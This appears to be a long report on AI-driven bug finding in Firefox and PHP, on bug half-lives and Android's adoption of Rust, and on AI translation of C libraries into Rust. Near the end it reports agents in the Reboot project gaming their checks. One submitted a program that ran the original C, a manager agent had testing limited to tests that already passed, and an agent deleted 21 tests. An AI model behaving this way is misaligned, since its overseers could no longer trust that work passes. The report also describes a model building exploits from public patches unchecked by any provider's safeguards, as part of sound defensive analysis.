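Mythos Preview's first search of Firefox found 271 of the 423 bugs that Mozilla fixed in April, all of them fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Outsiders reported another 41 of April's bugs. The remaining 111 were split roughly evenly among bugs that Mythos Preview found but Mozilla fixed in other releases, bugs that other models found in the same pipeline, and bugs found by fuzzing and other methods. The pipeline therefore found about 345 of the 423 bugs, or four in five.

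The evidence for the months after April is indirect. Antipov (2026) reported in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla said in October it had shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same part of 2025. Combined with the monthly chart, this implies an average of at least 130 fixes a month after April, far below the April peak but about six times the 2025 rate.

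The number of flaws fixed in the latest releases shows no clear decline. Firefox 158 fixed 77 in mid-October, according to eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026). Firefox 159 fixed 167 on October 27, of which Mozilla rated 108 high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

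Mozilla used to group the memory errors it found itself under a few entries in the CVE catalogue, so three entries for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. It now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). A jump in Firefox's CVE count between spring and autumn would therefore mean little. The autumn numbers are closer to the counts of individual bugs in Mozilla's chart.

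### Whether the bugs run out

People disagreed about the value of finding bugs long before AI could do it. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, asked in a 2004 paper whether finding security holes was a good idea. His data on published vulnerabilities could not rule out that people keep finding bugs in a program at a constant rate for years. If so, fixing one more bug hardly reduces the number left, but publishing it shows attackers how to break into every machine without the fix. At the Black Hat conference in 2014, the security researcher Dan Geer asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse enough that each fix makes a program noticeably safer, or so dense that one more fix is a waste of effort.

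Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, writing that the technology favours defenders if they can patch and get the patches to users quickly.

A simple model makes the question about supply more precise. Suppose a program has *B* bugs, each search finds a fixed share *p* of them, and the developers fix everything the search finds. New code then adds *a* bugs before the next search, which therefore starts with

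*B′* = (1 − *p*)*B* + *a*.

The table starts with 1,000 bugs. Each search finds 30 percent of them, and new code adds 20 bugs between searches.

| Search | Bugs before | Found and fixed | Bugs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| 2 | 720 | 216 | 504 |
| 3 | 524 | 157 | 367 |
| 5 | 291 | 87 | 204 |
| 10 | 104 | 31 | 73 |
| Long run | 67 | 20 | 47 |

The number of bugs present before each search levels off at *a*/*p*, which is about 67 here. Each search then finds 20 bugs, as many as new code adds, whatever the value of *p*. A search that found only 5 percent of the bugs would also end up finding 20 each time, but it would leave 380 behind. A low, steady count of bugs found is therefore not evidence that few remain.

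For example, Firefox's bug count stayed near 21 a month throughout 2025, which looked like the bottom row of the table, but a better search then found hundreds of bugs that had been there all along. The model's fixed share is too simple because a fuzzer can find some bugs easily and has almost no chance of finding others.

High counts can also mislead. If *p* doubled to 60 percent at the sixth search, that search would find 134 bugs instead of 67, even though the program would have fewer bugs than at the start of any earlier search. Better models may likewise explain part of October's total. Mozilla's figures show that it had not run out of bugs by the autumn, but not how many remain.

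Security depends on how many bugs are left for an attacker to find. If an attacker's search finds 10 percent of the 47 remaining bugs, it finds about five, and a complete attack on a browser may need only two. To bring the number the attacker is expected to find below one, the defenders could raise *p* from 30 to 70 percent or cut *a*, the number of new bugs, from 20 to 4. AI searches mainly raise *p*. Memory-safe languages and checking each change before it goes into the program both reduce *a*. Mozilla said in the spring that it planned to use AI for these checks, and Antipov reports that its developers now check new changes.

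The calculation assumes that the attacker's search is independent of the defender's. Attackers who use the same AI model will tend to miss the same bugs, so the defenders do better than calculated. But attackers who get a stronger model first will find bugs that the defenders could not. Holley's argument therefore depends on defenders having the best models early and keeping that lead.

### What design changes blocked

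A change of design can block a whole line of attack. Part of Firefox's parent process runs JavaScript, in which objects inherit properties from a shared object called a prototype. An attacker who changes a prototype changes the behaviour of every object that relies on it. Several researchers had escaped the sandbox by doing this to the parent process. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default so that nothing could change them, instead of fixing each case separately.

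Mozilla found many attempts at this kind of escape in the logs of its AI searches, and the frozen prototypes had stopped them. Changing a prototype doesn't corrupt memory, so rewriting the parent process's C++ code in Rust would not have stopped these attempts.

Mozilla had less success with RLBox, which confines third-party libraries inside a Firefox process so that a memory error in a library cannot reach the rest of the browser. The browser still has to use the library's results, so it checks each value when copying it out. The AI search found a gap in those checks that allowed an escape. RLBox greatly reduces the code that must be correct, from a whole library to a set of checks, but attackers can then concentrate on those checks.

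### The patch gap

An N-day is a disclosed vulnerability that some users have not yet patched. Every security fix in an open-source program creates one, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. According to Cornelißen's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships them, with descriptions that make them look like ordinary improvements. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines.

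Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how much an attacker can do in that time. They used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. They gave it a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public when that version came out. They asked it to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

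GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. It had up to 48 hours for each, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, though the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, partly on building a realistic test environment. No provider's safeguards stopped them.

The attacks on the most recent versions relied on both published fixes and a separate, unpublished vulnerability. Mozilla patched that vulnerability in Firefox 159, so the same method should now be harder. The researchers also spent about $100,000 attacking Chrome without success, but they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from such attacks.

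The experiment shows that the defenders' lead was short. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. GLM 5.3 came out in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in calling GLM 5.3 dangerous, but the Firefox attacks are independent evidence that the model is dangerous.

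Mozilla now ships updates every week, as Google does for Chrome. It also keeps the tests that accompany security fixes private until users have the patch, because a test can reveal how to trigger the bug. An attacker usually needs a second bug to leave the sandbox, so Mozilla intends to release fixes for the two layers at different times. A published patch would then expose at most one of the bugs an attacker needs. Antipov reports no date for this change. A week is still longer than the two days GLM 5.3 had, and people don't always install updates right away.

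Keeping source code secret gives limited protection. Ament and colleagues say Anthropic has shown that Mythos can recover a fix from the compiled program on Windows. There are also many N-days. EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and wrote 948 working exploits that give a user more privileges.

Some of the delay is beyond a developer's control. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) divides patching into triage, writing the patch, testing, review by partners, delivery and activation. AI can speed up the first three. But mobile carriers have to approve some phone updates, and some patches take effect only after the user restarts the machine.

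### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. PHP programmers cannot make the memory errors that C allows, but the interpreter that runs their programs is written in C. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers fixed two critical flaws in the interpreter that could let an outsider run commands on a web server. The security companies Calif and Wiz had found them together with OpenAI, according to Calif's *php2shell*.

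*Picking apart PHP2Shell* (AndrewMohawk, 2026) shows that both flaws were memory errors. In one, the interpreter marks a slot in an internal array as ready before filling it. If the request hits its memory limit at that moment, PHP starts cleaning up and reads the unfilled slot as though it held a real value. In the other, a PHP process that handles many requests keeps a memory address after the request that owned the memory has ended. In both cases, PHP can end up treating attacker-controlled bytes as its own data. Safe Rust forbids both mistakes, although an interpreter written in Rust might well use unsafe code to manage memory.

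Word of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that several security companies also saw early attempts. US authorities then warned that attackers were exploiting PHP2Shell, according to Security NEXT. Address randomisation makes such attacks harder. AndrewMohawk could trigger each bug separately, but running a command also required the memory addresses inside the targeted PHP process.

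Within days of the first patches, researchers revealed another PHP2Shell bug, for which PHP's developers did not issue an emergency patch, according to *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026). In November the developers fixed seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of which resulted from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Calif traces the problem back to 2004, when Stefan Esser found the first remotely exploitable flaw in the way PHP handles its memory limit. The fix for that flaw left the memory-limit mechanism in place, and the mechanism produced another flaw 22 years later.

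The October release covered PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5. Sites that still run 8.1 or older are the hardest to protect, according to Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026). Other products contain PHP, and their users have to wait for the maker to release a fix. PHP2Shell affected PAN-OS, the operating system of Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, and Security NEXT reported that fixed versions were coming out in stages. Mozilla had more than 100 contributors and an update system that reaches most of its users within days. Even if an AI model finds a bug quickly, a small project may have only one volunteer to fix it, and a device whose maker has stopped supporting it will never receive the patch.

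## Android: writing new code in Rust and leaving the old code in C++

Around 2019, Android's developers began to write new code in memory-safe languages, leaving most of the old C and C++ alone except to fix bugs. Much of the system already used Java and Kotlin, and the developers adopted Rust for work that needs C's low-level control. In the Firefox model above, this policy reduces *a*, the number of bugs that new code adds, and relies on ordinary bug-fixing to reduce the number already there.

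One reason to leave old code in C++ is the cost of rewriting it. Wallach's *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. The other reason is that old code should contain fewer bugs per line than new code. Google (2024) concluded from this that it did not need to rewrite all its existing code, and that the money was better spent on letting Rust and C++ call each other safely. It gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for this.

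### The half-life of a bug

If developers remove the same fraction of the remaining bugs in a piece of code each year, as in the Firefox model, the density of bugs (the number per line) falls exponentially:

density after *t* years = starting density × 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

Here *h* is the half-life, the time it takes to remove half the bugs.

Google took one estimate of the half-life *h* from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), which estimated lifetimes for 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source C and C++ projects, mostly by dating the lines of code that each fix changed. The average lifetime was 1,501 days. In exponential decay the half-life is 0.693 times the average lifetime, so *h* is 1,041 days, or 2.85 years. After five years the vulnerability density is therefore 2<sup>−5/2.85</sup> = 0.30 of its starting value, or 3.4 times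 lower. In Android and Chromium, Google saw shorter lifetimes, averaging about 2.5 years. That makes *h* 1.73 years and the density of five-year-old code 7.4 times lower than that of new code.

The half-life varies widely between projects. The average lifetimes below are from Alexopoulos and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated with the formula.

| Project | Average lifetime (days) | Half-life (years) | Bugs left after five years |
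|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 758 | 1.4 | 9% |
| Firefox | 1,339 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 3.3 | 35% |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 | 4.9 | 50% |
| PHP | 2,872 | 5.5 | 53% |

Google's ratio of 7.4 is thus a poor guide to a project like PHP, where half the bugs survive for more than five years.

The ratio is probably too high even for Google's own code. A program that grows quickly has more young code than old, so most of the bugs people find in it would be young even if age made no difference. Google's simulation of its policy assumes the codebase doubles every six years. Bugs with an average lifetime of 2.5 years disappear at a rate of 0.40 a year, and growth at that speed accounts for 0.12 of this. At the remaining rate of 0.28 a year, bug density halves about every 2.4 years and falls only about fourfold in five years.

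Some of the decline is real, however. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared the age of vulnerable code with that of code in general in four projects, and found that the vulnerable code was younger on average. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues also found that both programs became less vulnerable, OpenBSD over 22 years and Firefox over nine. They add that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors, which fits the idea that the improvement comes from fixing old bugs.

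In Google's simulation, developers take ten years to move new work to safe languages. The total amount of unsafe code still grows during that time, but memory-safety bugs drop sharply because less and less of that code is new.

### Android's results

Memory-safety bugs made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024. In 2025 their share fell below 20 percent for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The 2025 figure covers both Google's code and the third-party open-source code in the Android platform.

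The share of vulnerabilities that are memory-safety bugs can fall because other kinds become more common, so the number of memory-safety bugs matters too. Google counted 27 by September 2024 and extrapolated to 36 for the full year. The number has fallen since 2019, except for a slight rise in 2023, when researchers reported unusually many vulnerabilities of all kinds.

It is less certain how much of this is due to the change of language, because there is no version of Android without Rust to compare with. Google was also making its old C and C++ code safer during those years, which it gives as a possible reason the results were better than its simulation predicted.

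These shares also predate the AI searches of 2026. Monthly totals have since varied widely. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports 25 fixes in October, and *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports 216 in November. The totals do not separate memory errors from other bugs, but memory errors have certainly not gone away. December's update fixed 85 flaws, and RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) describes three that could let an attacker run code without any action by the user. One was an out-of-bounds write in a video decoder, and another was memory corruption in the software that carriers use for voice calls.

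By late 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. Google calls this a more than 1,000-fold reduction.

One bug is too few for a precise rate. The top of a 95 percent confidence interval would be between five and six bugs, or about one per million lines, still some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to search it. But given the half-lives above, they would already have found 39 to 55 percent of the bugs in two-year-old code, so age might explain a factor of two or three. It is harder to adjust for what the code does. People search a decoder that reads files from strangers much more thoroughly than a settings menu, and Google did not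 match the two languages component by component. This could distort the ratio considerably, though it would be surprising if it explained most of a thousandfold difference.

About 4 percent of Android's Rust is in unsafe blocks. If those 200,000 lines were as buggy as C, they should contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Only one has been found so far in Android's Rust, a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, regions that crash the program if it tries to access them, and this would have made the bug unexploitable. Not every Android phone uses that allocator, but Vander Stoep writes that Google is working with phone makers to make it mandatory.

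A rollback undoes a change that has caused problems. For medium and large changes, Google's rollback rate in Rust was about a quarter of its rate in C++. Rust changes also spent about 25 percent less time in code review and needed about 20 percent fewer revisions.

Google compared changes of similar size made by its own Android developers between 2023 and 2025. Many of these developers write both Rust and C++, which makes it less likely that Rust simply attracted better programmers. If early enthusiasts had caused the gap in rollback rates, it should have narrowed as more people took up Rust, but the Rust rate kept falling. The comparison does not account for the age of the component. A change to a 15-year-old C++ service can break many components that depend on it, while a new Rust component has few dependents. Some of the fourfold difference may therefore come from working on new software.

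### Bugs that older tools could not find

The half-life calculation includes only bugs that somebody found. The data from Alexopoulos and colleagues end in about 2020, before AI models could find bugs. Bugs that nobody knew how to find are missing from the data. Their number also does not decay, because the decay comes only from developers finding and fixing bugs.

AI models have now found several very old bugs, including the 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, the 20-year-old one in Firefox and the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD described above. The software company Curtail describes another, which Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. If a video frame has exactly 65,536 slices, one slice's number matches a value that the decoder reserves as a marker, and the decoder writes outside its buffer. The bug had gone undetected for 16 years, despite more than five million automated tests.

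A few very old bugs do not refute the half-life argument. In the older data, the exponential curve fits well up to about 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, which covers 98 percent of the vulnerabilities. The other 2 percent, about 100 bugs, were even older when people found them without modern AI. Companies also tend to publicise their oldest finds. A proper test would date all the bugs from a large AI search, such as the 423 that Mozilla fixed in April, and compare the number per line in old and new code.

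The result would depend on how many bugs the older tools could not find. As an invented example, suppose a new component has 100 bugs that those tools can find and 50 that they cannot. With a half-life of 2.85 years, about 3 of the 100 are left after 15 years, along with all 50 of the others. Counting only the bugs the older tools can find, the component has 38 times fewer than when it was new. For an attacker whose AI model can find both kinds, the count falls only from 150 to 53, or about threefold. Whenever the hard bugs are more than a small minority, old code looks much worse when both kinds are counted.

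Alexopoulos and colleagues expected a powerful new bug-finding tool to raise the average bug lifetime at first, by turning up very old bugs, and then to lower it by catching new bugs soon after their introduction. They looked for this pattern in Linux after modern fuzzers arrived around 2016 and did not find it. AI may produce it if defenders run the searches and fix what they find. Old code would then become safer again, and the half-life of its bugs might be much shorter than before.

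AI therefore weakens Google's case for leaving old code in C++, but not its case for writing new code in Rust. Old C and C++ code can no longer be considered safe because of its age if nobody searches it with current models. Phone makers are also slow to patch. Google works with a 90-day patch window for Android, while GLM 5.3 needed at most two days to build each of its attacks on Firefox. The case for using Rust in new code does not depend on any half-life for bugs. New C++ code would still be the worst place for them, since it has the hard-to-find ones as well as the easy ones.

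### What Google now does with old code

Google's closest thing to a reply is that it no longer leaves old code entirely alone. Its AI agents search existing code and have found vulnerabilities that had been there for years, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Outsiders also use AI to search the code, with less success. By October they had sent in so many automated reports, many of them invalid, that Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty programme for open-source software.

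Google also replaces old code where an attack would do the most harm. Firmware, the software built into a device's hardware components, often lacks the mitigations that protect ordinary programs. SecurityWeek reports that Google's engineers recommend drop-in Rust replacements for parts of it. After Google's researchers showed they could take over a Pixel phone's modem from the internet, the company added a Rust component to the Pixel 10's modem and kept the C and C++ code around it, according to Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026).

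In a larger translation, Google is using its Gemini 4 Argon model to move more than 800,000 lines of the kernel of Fuchsia, another of its operating systems, to Rust, according to Antipov (2026), in *Google родил терминатора для переписывания легаси*. The 2024 post assumed that rewriting was expensive, and that is changing, but this doesn't contradict the post's claim that Google need not rewrite everything.

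### AI agents writing Rust

AI now writes much of the new code, so choosing a language for new code increasingly means choosing which language AI agents should write. *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (Matsakis, 2026) argues that Rust suits them well. Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's main designers, jokes that people would expect him to think so.

Matsakis argues that tests are a weak check on code written by an agent. The program may pass the first few tests and then fail the next one in a way he cannot imagine a person causing, because the agent has misunderstood the logic he wanted. Rust's compiler rejects whole kinds of mistakes, and the agent can read the error message and try again without waiting for a person. He accepts that the compiler cannot show that a program is correct, so an agent that misunderstands its task will still produce logic bugs.

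AI agents also strengthen the case for memory-safe languages. They can produce code faster than people can review it, but the compiler can check all of it. Rust's main drawback has been the effort of satisfying the borrow checker, and agents take over much of that effort. Agents might use unsafe code to silence the compiler, but a project can prevent this with one line, `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which makes the compiler reject any unsafe block in the project's own code.

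Most measurements so far are of quantity. Matsakis quotes David Tolnay, a prominent Rust developer, as saying that Meta's engineers had written twice as much Rust in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. In the summer Anthropic began using an AI-written Rust version of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, inside its coding tool Claude Code. The change added more than a million lines and cost an estimated $165,000 in model fees, according to Willison (2026), or about 17 cents a line, not counting the engineers' time. The developers relied on a test suite with a million assertions and on adversarial code review. Claude Code started 10 percent faster on Linux, but after about a month of use hardly anyone had otherwise noticed the switch.

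These figures show that agents can write working Rust in bulk. Testing whether Rust makes agents' code safer would require giving agents the same tasks in Rust and C++ and counting the vulnerabilities. Google's figures up to 2025 are the best substitute because they compare the two languages, but they don't separate human-written code from AI-written code.

### Rust in the Linux kernel and Windows

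Android runs on the Linux kernel, which is written mainly in C. Version 6.12 was the first Android kernel to support Rust, and Google shipped its first production Rust driver with it. Google is also developing a Rust graphics driver with the chip designer Arm and the software company Collabora.

Microsoft has used Rust to replace some existing parts of Windows. According to the software company SoftwareSeni, these include the text-rendering system DirectWriteCore and some of the graphics code in Win32k, a part of the Windows kernel that has regularly had vulnerabilities. Microsoft also uses Rust in the infrastructure of Azure, its cloud service.

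Rust is only a small part of Windows and Linux. Joel Marcey of the Rust Foundation told ReversingLabs, a security company, that neither is likely to become all Rust in the foreseeable future, because both have decades of old code and hardware that depends on it. He expects Rust to spread mainly through new components, as it has in Android.

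## giflib: translating an existing C library into Rust with AI

Google leaves most of Android's old C and C++ in place partly because rewriting it by hand costs too much. AI models may make rewriting it affordable. In August 2026, Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* described how the company had used AI to create a Rust version of giflib, a C library that reads and writes GIF images.

giflib dates from 1989. According to the maintainers' GIFLIB page, it runs in web browsers, game consoles, smartphones and probably cash machines. It suits a translation experiment because it is small and has few dependencies. The maintainers call it mature code that needs only occasional, very minor fixes, so a translation would not have to keep up with frequent changes. It also reads files from untrusted sources, so attackers could exploit its memory errors.

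Giflib still had memory errors despite its age. The change log in AlmaLinux's *fix CVE-2026-26740* (2026), a patch from a Linux distribution, lists two fixes between March and June 2026, one for freeing the same block of memory twice and one for writing outside a buffer.

### How Google made the translation

According to *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, asked the company's Gemini model to translate about 3,000 lines of C into equivalent Rust. Gemini had trouble with the ownership and lifetimes of pointers, especially where the Rust code exchanges data with C programs, and people had to correct those parts. The engineers then repeatedly compared the two libraries' behaviour and used Gemini to repair the translation.

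Programs that use giflib call its functions by name and depend on its data structures having a fixed layout in memory. The engineers kept the original function names (symbols) so that existing C code could call the Rust version, but this also keeps some of the old interface's weaknesses. giflib gives its callers raw pointers to image data and accepts raw pointers back, and the Rust compiler cannot check what a C program has done with them in between. The code at this boundary therefore has to be unsafe Rust.

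The engineers decoded more than 30 million real GIF files with both libraries and checked that the images matched bit for bit. If every file matched and the files were a random sample, the chance of a mismatch on another such file would be below about one in ten million, with 95 percent confidence. Because attackers don't send typical files, the engineers also used differential fuzzing, which feeds the same generated inputs to two programs and compares what they do. The fuzzing ran for six days and used 200 million inputs.

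This testing exposed two faults in the original C. The code that unpacks compressed image data mishandled an unusual case, and an earlier patch had introduced a write outside a buffer. Outside researchers later reported the second fault, which became CVE-2026-26740. *CVE-2026-26740* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the fault's severity 8.2 out of 10 and describes the result as denial of service, meaning an attacker could crash the program.

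The bug involved a small block in a GIF file that holds settings such as how long to show a frame. When a program changed these settings, giflib wrote four bytes over the old block without checking that it had room for them. The fix took two lines of C.

Google's production systems were already running the Rust version when the report came out, 何 writes, so the bug did not affect them. Other users had to wait for a patch. INCIBE dates the entry for the bug to March 18. Moroney (2026) opened a Fedora ticket, *CVE-2026-26740 giflib*, the same day, and Fedora closed it as fixed on May 30, 73 days later. AlmaLinux's change log dates its fix to June 8. This Week in Rust (2026), a newsletter, listed Google's post on August 26, so the Rust version had probably been in use for more than five months by then.

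One source reports, without figures, that the Rust library is about as fast as the C one, and InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) also describes performance as unchanged. Once the decoder was in Rust, Google stopped running it in a sandbox, which shortened the service's slowest requests. This also removed the second barrier against any mistake in the unsafe code at the C boundary.

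### What a C pointer leaves out

The following C function is a shortened version of the kind of code at fault in giflib:

```c
void write_control(uint8_t *block, uint8_t flags, uint16_t delay) {
    block[0] = flags;
    block[1] = delay & 0xff;    // low byte
    block[2] = delay >> 8;      // high byte
}
```

A translator cannot tell from this function how long `block` is, which part of the program will free it, or whether another pointer to it exists. That information is elsewhere in the program or known only to the programmer. giflib keeps the length in a separate field called `ByteCount`, which is connected to the pointer only by convention.

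The best-known rule-based translator, c2rust, does not need the answers. It replaces each piece of C with the nearest Rust equivalent. Its output for this function would look roughly like this, with some type conversions left out:

```rust
pub unsafe extern "C" fn write_control(block: *mut u8, flags: u8, delay: u16) {
    *block.offset(0) = flags;
    *block.offset(1) = (delay & 0xff) as u8;
    *block.offset(2) = (delay >> 8) as u8;
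}
```

This is Rust, but `*mut u8` is a raw pointer and the function is unsafe, so a block of one byte still leads to a write outside it. A good programmer or an AI model could write this instead:

```rust
fn write_control(block: &mut [u8], flags: u8, delay: u16) -> Result<(), GifError> {
    let dest = block.get_mut(..3).ok_or(GifError::BlockTooShort)?;
    dest[0] = flags;
    dest[1..].copy_from_slice(&delay.to_le_bytes());
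    Ok(())
}
```

Here `block` is a slice, so a short block produces an error. But every caller must now supply a slice and handle the error, as must the callers' callers, so making one function safe can require changes across a whole program.

Shared pointers cause more trouble than missing lengths. C programs often change one object through several pointers, which Rust's borrowing rules forbid, so a translator may have to redesign the data. When AI agents translated the JavaScript interpreter mujs, for example, they replaced its hand-written garbage collector with Rust's `Rc<RefCell<…>>`. `Rc` counts an object's owners and frees the object when it has none left. `RefCell` checks the borrowing rules while the program runs and panics if they are broken. This removed the garbage collector's bugs, but the program now never frees objects that refer to one another in a circle.

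### Six interpreters in safe Rust

Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) translated mujs using Reboot, a system they built at the National University of Singapore and Amazon and describe in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*. They chose interpreters because these often handle untrusted input. PHP2Shell is an example of what a memory error in an interpreter can lead to.

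An interpreter is hard to translate one function at a time, because a feature such as exception handling involves code in many files. Reboot therefore removes features from the C program, one or a few at a time, until almost nothing is left. The simplest of the 17 versions of mujs can only print fixed text. AI agents translate that version into Rust and then put the features back, running the tests at each step. One agent translates the code, others test and review it, and a manager agent reads their reports and decides what happens next.

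All six translations compiled without any unsafe blocks and passed every test available to the agents. The researchers had also written 126 to 218 further tests for each program, all of which the original C passes and none of which the agents saw. The table gives the results, with c2rust's output for comparison.

| Program | Lines of C | Lines of Rust, Reboot | Lines of Rust, c2rust | Raw pointers declared, c2rust | Unseen tests passed, Reboot |
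|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 6,332 | 9,514 | 28,215 | 2,327 | 78.8% |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 6,784 | 18,519 | 1,199 | 78.6% |
| wren | 8,325 | 12,191 | 22,156 | 3,366 | 91.8% |
| picoc | 8,486 | 14,259 | 28,930 | 5,722 | 69.5% |
| mujs | 17,090 | 16,235 | 46,002 | 5,158 | 74.8% |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 24,348 | 97,354 | 7,701 | 61.6% |

Reboot's output declares no raw pointers. But c2rust's output passed all the provided tests on four programs and 184 of 187 on mujs. It failed every test on picoc because of how c2rust handles variable-length structures. Rule-based translation usually preserves a program's behaviour, including its memory errors, while a language model can remove those errors but may change other behaviour. Some tools try to combine the two approaches, such as C2SaferRust, which uses a language model to reduce the unsafe code in c2rust's output. Its version of the command-line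 tool `tail` had 11,663 lines and 297 raw pointers, while Reboot's had 2,511 lines and no raw pointers.

Each of the six translations took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780 in model fees. People intervened 1 to 11 times per program, for about five minutes each time, mostly to clarify the task or correct an agent that had gone off track. They never edited the code. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older than the Claude models in the exploit tests on FreeBSD and Firefox, so a current model would probably do better.

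To measure the security gain, Wang and colleagues put 20 known vulnerabilities back into mujs, translated it again and ran the original attacks on the result. None of the 15 memory errors could still corrupt memory, though some attacks still crashed the program in another way. Two attacks that make the interpreter call itself until it runs out of stack also still worked, as expected, because Rust does not limit recursion. Two logic bugs disappeared, although Rust doesn't prevent logic bugs. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned the published fixes in training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recalling those fixes rather than from the change of language.

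The Rust versions, which nobody had tried to optimise, were slower. For five of the six programs, the median test took 1.28 to 1.51 times as long as in C, and the whole test suite took 1.16 to 2.62 times as long. An optimised rewrite can be faster than the C original. The developer of ast-grep, a code-search tool, used AI to rewrite the C core of its parser, Tree-sitter, and then to simplify and tune it. The new parser is 30 percent faster than the C version, and ast-grep as a whole is about 22 percent faster.

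The agents also cut corners. When the researchers tried to translate pocketpy without removing features first, the translating agent submitted a program that ran the original C version. On a second attempt, the manager agent told the testing agent to check only the tests that already passed. During the translation of mujs, an agent deleted 21 tests it was supposed to update. A project that relies on agents to check other agents needs some controls that the agents cannot alter. Reboot keeps its logs and control software outside the agents' containers.

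### Checking that old and new behave alike

Wang and colleagues' results show that a translation can pass all the provided tests and still fail many others. They had the agents translate mujs feature by feature, and also in one go, without removing features. Both versions passed all 187 provided tests, which covered 88 percent of the lines of C. But of the 9,853 official JavaScript conformance tests that the C version passes, the feature-by-feature version passed 8,268 and the other only 3,538.

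Differential fuzzing can try far more cases, because the old program supplies the expected output for each one. Runtime Verification, a formal methods company, used this technique on a Linux kernel parser that it rewrote in safe Rust behind the same C interface. The C parser contained CVE-2024-53104, a bug caused by a mismatch between a first pass, which counts entries to decide how much memory to allocate, and a second pass, which writes them. The company kept both passes in its copy of the C code, since a simplified copy could not have had the bug. It also marked and documented every place where the Rust departs from the C, so that others can check them.

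A fuzzer can still miss a difference that depends on one rare input, and it detects differences only in what it is programmed to compare. For example, Google's check on decoded images would not show whether the new library uses more memory or behaves differently when a program calls its functions in an unusual order. A logic bug copied exactly from C to Rust would also go undetected, because both libraries would produce the same result.

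Some mismatches between the C and Rust versions are improvements, because the original can be at fault, as with the out-of-bounds write in giflib. If `write_control` receives a one-byte block, the C version overwrites whatever comes next in memory, while the safe Rust version returns an error. The C standard does not define what should happen in this case, so the old program's behaviour can't be used as the right answer, and a person has to decide what the new program should do.

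A proof of equivalence would cover every input. It needs a mathematical model of both programs and a definition of equivalent behaviour that exempts the inputs on which the C program corrupts memory. Wang and colleagues describe one such tool, VERT, which verifies a Rust translation against a version of the original program in WebAssembly, a simple low-level format. Even a translation with a complete proof would keep the old program's logic bugs, because the proof shows only that the two versions behave the same way.

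For a library like giflib, the best practical check is probably testing on real files and differential fuzzing, since the input is a single file and a program can compare the output images exactly. These checks are harder to apply to software that keeps state for weeks or communicates with other machines.

### How large a program AI can translate

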